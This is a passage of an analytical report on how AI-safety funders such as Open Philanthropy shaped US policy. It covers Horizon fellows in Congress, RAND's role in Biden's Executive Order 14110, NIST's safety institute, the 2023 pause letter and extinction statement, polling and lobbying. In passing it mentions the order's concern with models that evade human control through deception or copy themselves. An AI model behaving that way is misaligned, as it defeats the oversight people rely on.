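Zwetsloot answered the charge in the Chronicle about six weeks later. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and does not teach any to its fellows, who decide with their hosts what to work on. His examples of their work included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

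These examples are evidence against the idea that fellows spent their time warning about extinction. But none of them involves work in a congressional office, so they are less informative about Congress, where the accusation was most serious. For the first class, Open Philanthropy said only that the fellow in Heinrich's office would handle technology and energy and support the Senate AI Caucus, and it didn't say what the fellow at Senate Commerce would work on.

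A programme can also have a slant because it selects people who already share it. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2022 that it wanted people with an interest in, or expertise relevant to, the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. In a later call for applicants, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon asks for expertise in a technology and does not mention the long term. Judging by the wording alone, the critics' suspicion is more plausible for the early classes than for the recent ones.

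Some people inside the AI safety movement have the opposite complaint. The forum post *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* warns that many of Horizon's people do not put extinction risk first, and that some fellows are working against efforts to reduce it. The evidence is thin, since the author relied on conversations and added that other people had met a minority of Horizon fellows who did share the concern. A source close to Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that opinions there vary, and some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. This disagreement suggests that Horizon does not require people to agree with its main funder.

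Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy had been "hands-off" from the beginning and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. This policy would exclude a donor who wanted votes for a particular bill, but not one who wanted Washington to take catastrophic risk more seriously and left the details to the fellows. The second aim is closer to what Open Philanthropy said it hoped to achieve. Under the terms Open Philanthropy published for the 2023 intake, a fellow needed its agreement, as well as the host's, to stay for a second term, which gave it more control than "hands-off" suggests. Nobody has reported that it used this power to reward or punish anyone's views.

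His best reply is that the host directs the work. Senators choose their fellows, can ignore their advice, and answer to voters for what they sponsor. But an aide who knows more about AI than anyone else in the office will often decide which problems reach the senator and which experts get a meeting, and the senator cannot easily correct for an omission that nobody else in the office would notice.

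The Chronicle also asked about fellows who come from large AI companies. Zwetsloot replied that former employees are sometimes quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there. That is a fair point about their opinions, but it leaves out their financial interests, since people who leave a young company often keep a stake in it.

### What would show that a fellow changed a bill

It is easy to show that a fellow worked on AI policy, but harder to show that the fellow changed a bill. That would require a draft or memo that predates the relevant text, testimony from the office that it had not already planned to do the same thing, and some reason to think that another aide or a lobbyist would not have supplied the idea anyway. Influence would be hard to show for Blumenthal's licensing plan, for example. His fellow came from OpenAI, whose chief executive had endorsed licensing at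 a public Senate hearing in May, so the senator did not need a fellow to hear of the idea.

Researchers could also compare the number of AI bills, letters and hearing questions from offices with fellows and from similar offices without them, before and after the fellows arrived. The comparison would need care, because offices that already care about AI are more likely to ask for a fellow. Heinrich's office, for example, was involved in the Senate AI Caucus when its fellow started in 2022. If it produced more AI legislation than similar offices in 2023, much of the difference might have existed without the fellow.

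Nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill in 2023. Lazzaro's account of Politico's investigation lists the fellows' offices but doesn't identify any clause, amendment or memo that a fellow wrote.

In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's had also written letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

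The timing suggests that a fellow may have influenced Banks, but he had other reasons to act. National security hawks have long supported chip controls as a way to slow China's military use of AI, and Banks, an Indiana Republican, could have reached that position without an effective altruist's influence. The bill is also hard to reconcile with the claim that fellows serve the technology industry, since it would restrict whom Nvidia can sell to.

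Horizon's own profiles are firmer evidence of what some fellows did. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls". Another, at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether such controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that fellows worked on subjects their funder cared about, which is what Stretton objects to, but not that either office would have taken a different position without them.

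### Fellows from AAAS and TechCongress

Horizon was one of several ways for Congress to borrow experts. In September 2023, the law firm Akin reported in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* that six scientists had begun year-long AI fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). They worked for Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds, and for the Senate Banking Committee. Their earlier employers included universities, federal agencies, Microsoft, Meta and Google. Technology companies partly funded the programme.

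The conflict-of-interest argument applies more directly to the AAAS fellows than to Horizon's. Companies that build AI models can gain or lose money when Congress regulates them, so the conflict exists without any argument about diverted attention. AAAS, a respected scientific society, was an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, which gives some protection. Horizon was likewise an intermediary between Open Philanthropy and its fellows. A critic who thinks an intermediary removes the problem in one case needs to explain why it doesn't in the other.

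Heinrich and Rounds appear in both Akin's list and Politico's report, but they did not necessarily have two AI fellows each, because the programmes overlapped. Open Philanthropy had trained its congressional fellows through a partner, and Impala's profile of Horizon's own grantmaking, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress. Counting fellows by programme therefore risks counting the same person twice or missing the original donor.

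TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, the programme's sixteenth cohort. Eight work for Democrats and six for Republicans, counting committee staff by party, and one works for the House Appropriations Committee with no party given. Several cover AI, but the cohort's assignments also include data privacy, antitrust, power lines and the modernisation of Congress. Rounds, who had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow in 2023, has a TechCongress fellow working on AI and quantum technology.

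His office has used fellows repeatedly, which suggests a steady demand for technical help regardless of who pays for it, and makes the effect of any single programme harder to isolate. If Horizon had not existed in 2023, some of the same offices would probably have taken more fellows from AAAS or TechCongress. Those fellows might have had different priorities, but outside organisations would still have paid their salaries.

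### Horizon and its alumni by 2026

Horizon grew quickly after the controversy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advert that it had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time roles since 2022, and that another 35, its largest cohort, were joining in 2026. For 2027, it is offering fellows $130,000, junior fellows $78,000 and a new class of senior fellows at least $190,000. The senior fellows will typically have at least 12 years' experience and may advise senior decision-makers directly.

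The Washington Examiner reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also sent people to the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited some of its fellows. This record makes it hard to argue that Horizon serves one party. It is weaker evidence that Horizon is neutral on AI, because concern about catastrophic risk and support for chip controls are both found in each party.

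The programme's clearest success has been keeping people in government and policy. Horizon says more than 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and the Pentagon. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors written when Horizon had placed about 50 people, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in policy or government. The fellows it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and some would have found policy jobs without it.

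Zwetsloot sees this as the purpose of the programme. A critic can read the same figure as a sign that a donor's influence continues after its payments end. Once a former fellow joins a committee's payroll, the government pays the salary, and the foundation that paid for the first year does not have to be named on any Senate form. But the former fellow also no longer depends on that foundation and can disagree with it freely.

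In mid-2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced people into executive branch offices quickly. The launch came shortly after the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI security, and Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* links it to a shortage of federal staff who can deal with the subject. Horizon also runs a separate fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science. Horizon was recruiting for an administration whose adviser David Sacks had denounced the "Doomer Industrial Complex" a year earlier.

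### Congress's shortage of technical staff

Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee heads. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved its work. Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished the office in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts its final budget at $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Good Ventures' 2023 gift to Horizon was roughly a quarter of that $45 million.

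GAO took over part of the job in 2019 with a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, estimates that a new technology office would cost closer to $100 million a year. That is a tiny part of federal spending, but few politicians want to tell voters that Congress needs more staff.

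Individual offices are still badly short of help. Samuel Hammond, Graves's colleague, told Transformer that aides come to him with little more instruction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign* that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. In most members' offices, one aide handles AI alongside several other subjects and relies on briefings from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires.

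This shortage strengthens both sides of the argument about Horizon. Offices of both parties wanted the fellows because of it, and turning them away would have left many senators more dependent on briefings from AI companies. But it also gives each fellow more power, because few colleagues know enough to challenge what the fellow tells them. Kosar thinks outside-funded fellowships are broadly good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on others to supply expertise it could hire itself. Zwetsloot made a similar point in 2023, saying that fellowships were too small to meet the need and that government should have the capacity "in-house, permanently".

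Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting a fellow for his staff who will work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches.

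## RAND and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI

RAND acknowledges that its researchers helped with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. RAND received two large gifts from Open Philanthropy that same year. Its case is a better test of whether Open Philanthropy's money influenced the text of American policy than the Horizon fellowships, whose critics have not identified any clause that a fellow wrote.

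### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers far more than catastrophic risk. Biden told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, give researchers access to computing power, report on AI's effects on workers, and coordinate enforcement of civil rights law against discriminatory algorithms. The argument about RAND mostly concerns section 4, on safety and security.

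Section 4 placed its main duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

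Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make these developers report their training plans, the security around their models, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

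Section 4 required companies to notify the government, but it gave no official the power to stop them from training or releasing a model, even if they reported alarming test results.

Other parts of section 4 dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The order also directed the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI models.

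### Two gifts, and the timing of the second

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million in October, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Matheny had been the founding director of CSET and had then worked in Biden's White House. Open Philanthropy wrote that his past work had impressed it. Luke Muehlhauser, who was also on Anthropic's board that year, recommended both gifts.

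Matheny used the April money to launch a technology policy training programme and a fund for the research policymakers need on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists similar uses for the October money, plus RAND's graduate school and a new centre for studying China. A separate $14 million gift, also at Matheny's discretion, paid for biosecurity research and training.

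These were small sums for RAND. Cause IQ, a database built from tax returns, puts its revenue for the year to September 2023 at $467.2 million. The April gift was 1.2 per cent of that, and the April and October gifts together would have been 3.4 per cent. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* gives RAND's own figure for the previous financial year as $356.2 million, most of it from the federal government. Unlike the Center for AI Safety, RAND could have lost Open Philanthropy's support without endangering its survival.

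The gifts could matter more inside RAND than the percentages suggest, because Matheny could spend the money on subjects he chose, while a federal contract usually pays for work an agency has requested. A few million dollars of such flexible funding is enough to start a new line of research.

The October gift came too late to explain much of the order. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, presented recommendations to the Senate on 19 September, and Biden signed the order less than six weeks later. Money awarded in October could have paid for at most four weeks' work before the signing. Another $7.5 million in gifts for emerging technology followed in 2024. An organisation that expects a gift may try to please the donor before the money arrives, but nobody has shown that RAND did so.

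That leaves the April gift, but RAND was interested in the subject before then. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee on 8 March that AI was outpacing government policy and that the expertise needed to assess it was concentrated in private companies. His connection with Open Philanthropy went back further, since it had paid for most of CSET's work.

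### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND has admitted to a limited role in the order. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025), a RAND spokesperson said that its researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" at policymakers' request, but that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Republican and an opponent of the order, made the larger claims in a letter to Matheny, published on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order, especially section 4. He relied largely on a Politico report from December 2023, so the letter adds little independent support to Politico's findings.

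According to Cruz, Matheny "openly admitted" days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. The admission seems to have been less open, since *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of the Politico story, names a recording of an internal RAND meeting as one of its sources. Cruz also reports that a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The most serious allegation, from Politico, is that Alstott and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. The statement to Fox News neither confirms nor denies this.

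Matheny's reported admission could be consistent with the later claim that he had no role, since he could have been telling staff about work that others at RAND had done. But "technical expertise and analysis" is vague and could cover anything from checking a number to writing a page of the order.

An AI researcher interviewed by Politico and quoted by Liberty Nation said that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions rather than helping officials carry out their own plans, and that this made it an "influence operation". RAND says that officials came to it. The government often asks RAND for advice, and RAND runs four federally funded research centres. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND's job was to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

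Both accounts could be true, since an official might ask for ideas on a broad subject and then adopt the specific rule RAND sends back. Dated drafts and emails would show how much each side contributed. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that Cruz asked for documents and for a list of RAND's meetings with federal officials between June and November 2023. None of RAND's help with the order counted as lobbying for tax purposes.

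Personal ties may explain RAND's access better than the 2023 gifts. Alstott had worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. While at the White House, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, so he was not an outside-funded fellow. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

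CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, by the Examiner's count. If Open Philanthropy's money affected the order, it more plausibly did so through these earlier grants than through a gift to RAND in the month of the signing. The grants had supported the careers of people who were now in a position to give or request advice.

Cruz also made two charges about the purpose of RAND's work, one of which was that the order would protect established AI companies to which RAND had ties. Anthropic had named Matheny as one of five members of the trust that oversees it, and Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board. However, Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the two companies. The order's reporting duties would also have fallen first on the companies that trained the largest models, while smaller rivals stayed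 below the threshold.

His other charge was that the order would let the government control speech. Little in Section 4 supports this. The test results that companies had to report concerned matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves. The passages on synthetic content mainly cover labelling and detecting it, and preventing sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of real people.

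### Alstott's six recommendations beside the order

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Unlike the claims about private drafts, this one is easy to check.

In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could eventually let a single person cause a pandemic. He said the views were his own, not RAND's. The table shows his proposals beside the closest text in section 4.

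| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in section 4 | Match | Earlier or other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes checks on foreign cloud customers | Strong on reporting, partial on the rest | Order on foreign cloud customers, January 2021 |
| Developers protect frontier models from theft | Developers report how they protect their models | Partial | Company commitments, July 2023 |
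| Independent assessors test frontier models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Weak | Company commitments, July 2023 |
| Companies and agencies get a "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | None | None | Company commitments, July 2023, without the legal protection |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of synthesis machines verify their customers | A framework encourages customer screening | Partial | Earlier federal guidance |
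| Sellers screen genetic sequences above a set length for danger | The same framework encourages sequence screening, with no set length | Partial | Earlier federal guidance |

The order matches Alstott's proposals most closely on computing clusters, but the details differ. Alstott suggested covering clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order's interim threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, which would have taken tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100s, the leading chips of the time, so some clusters that he wanted the government to know about would not have been covered. He also wanted cluster owners to check anyone running a very large computation, whereas the order's customer checks applied only to foreigners.

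Those checks built on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to address foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. That earlier order weakens the argument that RAND invented the checks. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

Alstott said that the threshold for model security rules "could be" 10²⁶ operations, several times more than developers had used for any earlier model, and the order used the same figure for its reporting requirements. Of the similarities between his proposals and the order, this one most suggests RAND's influence. But Alstott wanted the government to require good security, while the order only required companies to describe the security they had.

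Alstott's proposal and the order differ most on independent assessment. He compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Assessors would examine a model before, during and after training, and a developer might have to hold back an unsafe model until it had fixed the problems, which is close to licensing. The order required developers to report test results to the government, but section 4 gave the government no power to block a release. It did, however, ask the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate models that might help people make weapons, which left stronger rules for later.

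His proposal for a safe harbour has no counterpart in section 4. Cruz's letter cites the whole order without identifying the provision he thought matched the proposal.

The two proposals on synthetic DNA fared better. Alstott wanted screening to be compulsory, with a threshold of perhaps 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Biden told the White House science office to write a framework that would encourage suppliers to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then require grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers that wanted to sell to federally funded laboratories would have had a strong reason to comply, but those that sold only to private buyers could have ignored it. Biden also told officials to draw on existing federal guidance, and the health department had published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010.

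Several of these ideas were already on the White House's agenda when Alstott testified at a Senate hearing in September. In July, seven companies had committed there to measures that included protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, and testing models before release, partly with independent experts. RAND might have advised officials on those commitments too, but the companies had their own reasons to support them.

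Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as he stated it. Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects but adopts none of the recommendations in full. The overlap is large enough to be consistent with RAND's admission that it helped, but it does not show whether the ideas came from RAND or the White House. Alstott had recently worked in the White House, and his testimony could have reflected plans that officials were already discussing.

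Some of the order's passages closest to worries about extinction risk have no counterpart in Alstott's six recommendations, which do not mention models that evade human control or copy themselves. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model included models that evade human control, and section 4 required companies to report any tests for self-copying. RAND may have suggested these passages privately, or officials may have taken them from the companies or other advisers.

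### The House Science Committee's letter to NIST

The next dispute was about who would do the research. Soon after the order, the administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. Section 4 of the order gives the testing work to NIST without naming an institute, although some accounts say the order created it. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) traces the institute to discussions at the British summit in November.

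On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the institute's plan to fund outside research. The signers included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. They complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from experts. They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. The letter's main passages are in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office.

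The signers wanted NIST to award money transparently and on scientific merit, and to hold grantees to the same standards as other recipients of federal research money. They asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose grantees. An open process would make it harder for a well-connected group to win funding without competition. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, they were also worried about tests that don't measure what they claim to, and about research that companies keep secret.

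DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a warning about RAND. The passages the signers released do not name RAND, and their criticism applies to the whole field. The criticism has some merit, since many of the field's researchers shared the same few funders. But the signers also said good tests for language models could take years to develop, which was a reason both to fund the work and to be careful with it.

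Lazzaro had listed the House Science Committee among the offices hosting a fellow whose salary Open Philanthropy funded. The fellow's presence did not stop the committee's leaders from publicly questioning, in their letter two months later, the quality of the research that Open Philanthropy had spent years supporting.

Members who signed the December letter could still support the institute. In February 2024, three signers, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined three other members in asking for an extra $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office. Four senators had made the same request in January, including Heinrich, Rounds and Young, whose AI fellows had featured in Politico's October report.

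The House committee later approved a bill to set up a centre for evaluating AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. After Trump won the 2024 election, Obernolte, a Republican, told MeriTalk that the institute would be "very critical" to the success of American AI.

### Revocation, and what came back

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. In an April 2024 paper quoted in Cruz's letter, RAND had warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order and urged Congress to consider more permanent legislation.

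Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more weight on helping American companies in its mission. The Daily Signal quotes Lutnick as saying that it would still make sure commercial systems met national security standards.

In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to some of the ideas it had rejected and embraced government evaluations of advanced AI models, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing group Humane Intelligence, called this a "180" in Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). Officials justified the evaluations by citing immediate threats to national security and said less about existential danger.

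On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as largely a cybersecurity measure. The order directs agencies to evaluate models' advanced hacking abilities and sets up a clearinghouse for information about security vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse is closer to Alstott's proposal for sharing safety problems than anything in section 4 of Biden's order is.

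Government testing returned under Trump, which makes RAND look less essential to the idea, although the administration could build on an existing institute. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained that presidents had built up and torn down the rules for frontier models several times since 2023 "by the stroke of a pen". The testing centre has also changed again. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

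## Two public letters and the first registered lobbyists

While RAND advised officials in private, two other nonprofits appealed to them publicly in the spring of 2023 by publishing short warnings with many signatures. By the end of the year, AI safety groups were paying lobbyists to ask Congress for specific laws. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran one of those groups, the Center for AI Policy, thinks the lobbyists came too late. He wrote in May 2025 that warnings from scientists and company heads had alarmed Congress in spring 2023, but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network to argue for one.

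### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers did not help draft it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause was aimed at the few companies able to train something larger than GPT-4 and would not have affected products already on sale or most AI research. The institute hoped these companies would use the time to agree on safer ways to proceed. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define, it suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, much like the reporting threshold later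 set in Biden's order. The letter proposed six other measures besides the pause.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The total later passed 50,000. Some early signatures were false because the text had leaked before its release and people added other people's names without their consent. The institute then improved its checks. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of their companies announced a pause.

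The letter had more effect on officials than on companies. The institute reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press governments to act on UNESCO's principles for AI ethics. Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, thought the letter had changed British policy. He said Prime Minister Rishi Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after it appeared, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). His remark is weak evidence that the letter caused the change, because he was criticising a rival approach to regulation and GPT-4 had come out in the same month as the letter.

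### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety asked for much less. In a one-sentence statement on 30 May, it said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that it hoped a succinct text would open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

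Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-founded and directs the center. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* credits the center with persuading major industry figures to make their concerns public. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and a former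 president of Estonia, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

The heads of the leading laboratories had good reason to treat the two texts differently. Under the pause letter, they would have had to stop their most important work, with no guarantee that their rivals would stop too. Mostaque had less to lose, since his company was best known for an image generator, and a pause might have given it time to catch up. The Future of Life Institute believed the large companies would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop. The May statement contained no deadline, training limit or proposal for a regulator. Altman had already endorsed licensing, so signing it committed him to nothing new.

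IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that many signatories were building the technology they were warning about. Critics suspected that the warnings served the companies, because talk of extinction can make a product sound more powerful than it is. The Future of Life Institute had already had to answer the charge that its own letter fed the hype. Critics also objected, as they did with the Horizon fellows, that warnings about future systems distracted politicians from the companies' current products.

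That explanation does not fit the academics on the list well, since most of them had no AI product to sell. Meta would have gained from hype too, yet its leaders did not sign, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". The executives' motives are harder to judge, because they could sincerely fear extinction and still benefit from governments consulting them about it.

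Sunak's response shows that people could agree with the statement without committing to much. He announced his AI summit during a trip to Washington, days after the statement came out. In an October speech he warned that humanity "could lose control of AI completely", though he called this unlikely, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then do nothing about it.

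### The AI Policy Institute's polls

Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur, launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 to advocate for rules on advanced AI and to measure public support for them. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Colson had helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at universities, but by then he was trying to distance himself from the movement. By October the institute said it had met two dozen lawmakers, and it planned to start formal lobbying soon.

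The polling company YouGov ran the AI Policy Institute's first survey online from 18 to 21 July, with 1,001 voters and a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow down the development and use of AI, and 83 per cent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. IAPP's *Poll* (2023), a news item from a privacy professionals' association, gives 86 per cent for the catastrophe question.

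The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* also reported that 76 per cent thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. A smaller share, 56 per cent, supported a federal agency to regulate AI, while 14 per cent opposed one and 30 per cent were unsure.

In September the AI Policy Institute asked 1,118 voters about more detailed proposals. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that respondents opposed open-sourcing powerful models by two to one, and that 66 per cent wanted AI companies to reserve a board seat for government regulators. Another of the institute's surveys, *Poll*, found 64 per cent in favour of an American law similar to the EU's AI Act. Axios, Vox and other outlets covered the institute's research and polling.

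Other pollsters also found a worried public, but less support for slowing down. In a poll by Public First, listed in AI Impacts' collection of American surveys on AI, 33 per cent wanted to slow development, 11 per cent wanted to accelerate it and 39 per cent wanted to continue at about the same pace. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 30 per cent thought the pace was fine and 2.5 per cent thought it was too slow.

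The wording probably explains much of the gap. In the institute's poll, 72 per cent chose slowing down and 8 per cent speeding up, which leaves 20 per cent for all other answers. When pollsters let people say the current pace was fine, about a third did. Concern about AI is less sensitive to wording. In an Ipsos survey, 75 per cent thought unchecked development was a bigger risk than regulation that slowed AI down, and 21 per cent thought the opposite. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that most voters favoured some regulation of AI, but not that seven in ten firmly wanted to slow it down.

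### The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety set up the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) sister organisation, to lobby. The fund's lobbying registration took effect on 11 September. U.S. Senate records list the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and biosecurity, as a lobbying client from 12 September.

The Action Fund spent $80,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to an article that the forum user Espiritdescali reposted. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million that year, but those totals cover all their lobbying, not just AI. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has since supported the Action Fund.

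The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's best-known campaign was for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. It co-sponsored the bill in 2024 with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California, according to Longterm Wiki. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Action Fund now describes its purpose as keeping America ahead in AI and protecting it from AI-related threats to national security. That is an easier message for Congress than a warning about extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with treating AI risk as a shared global priority.

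### The Center for AI Policy

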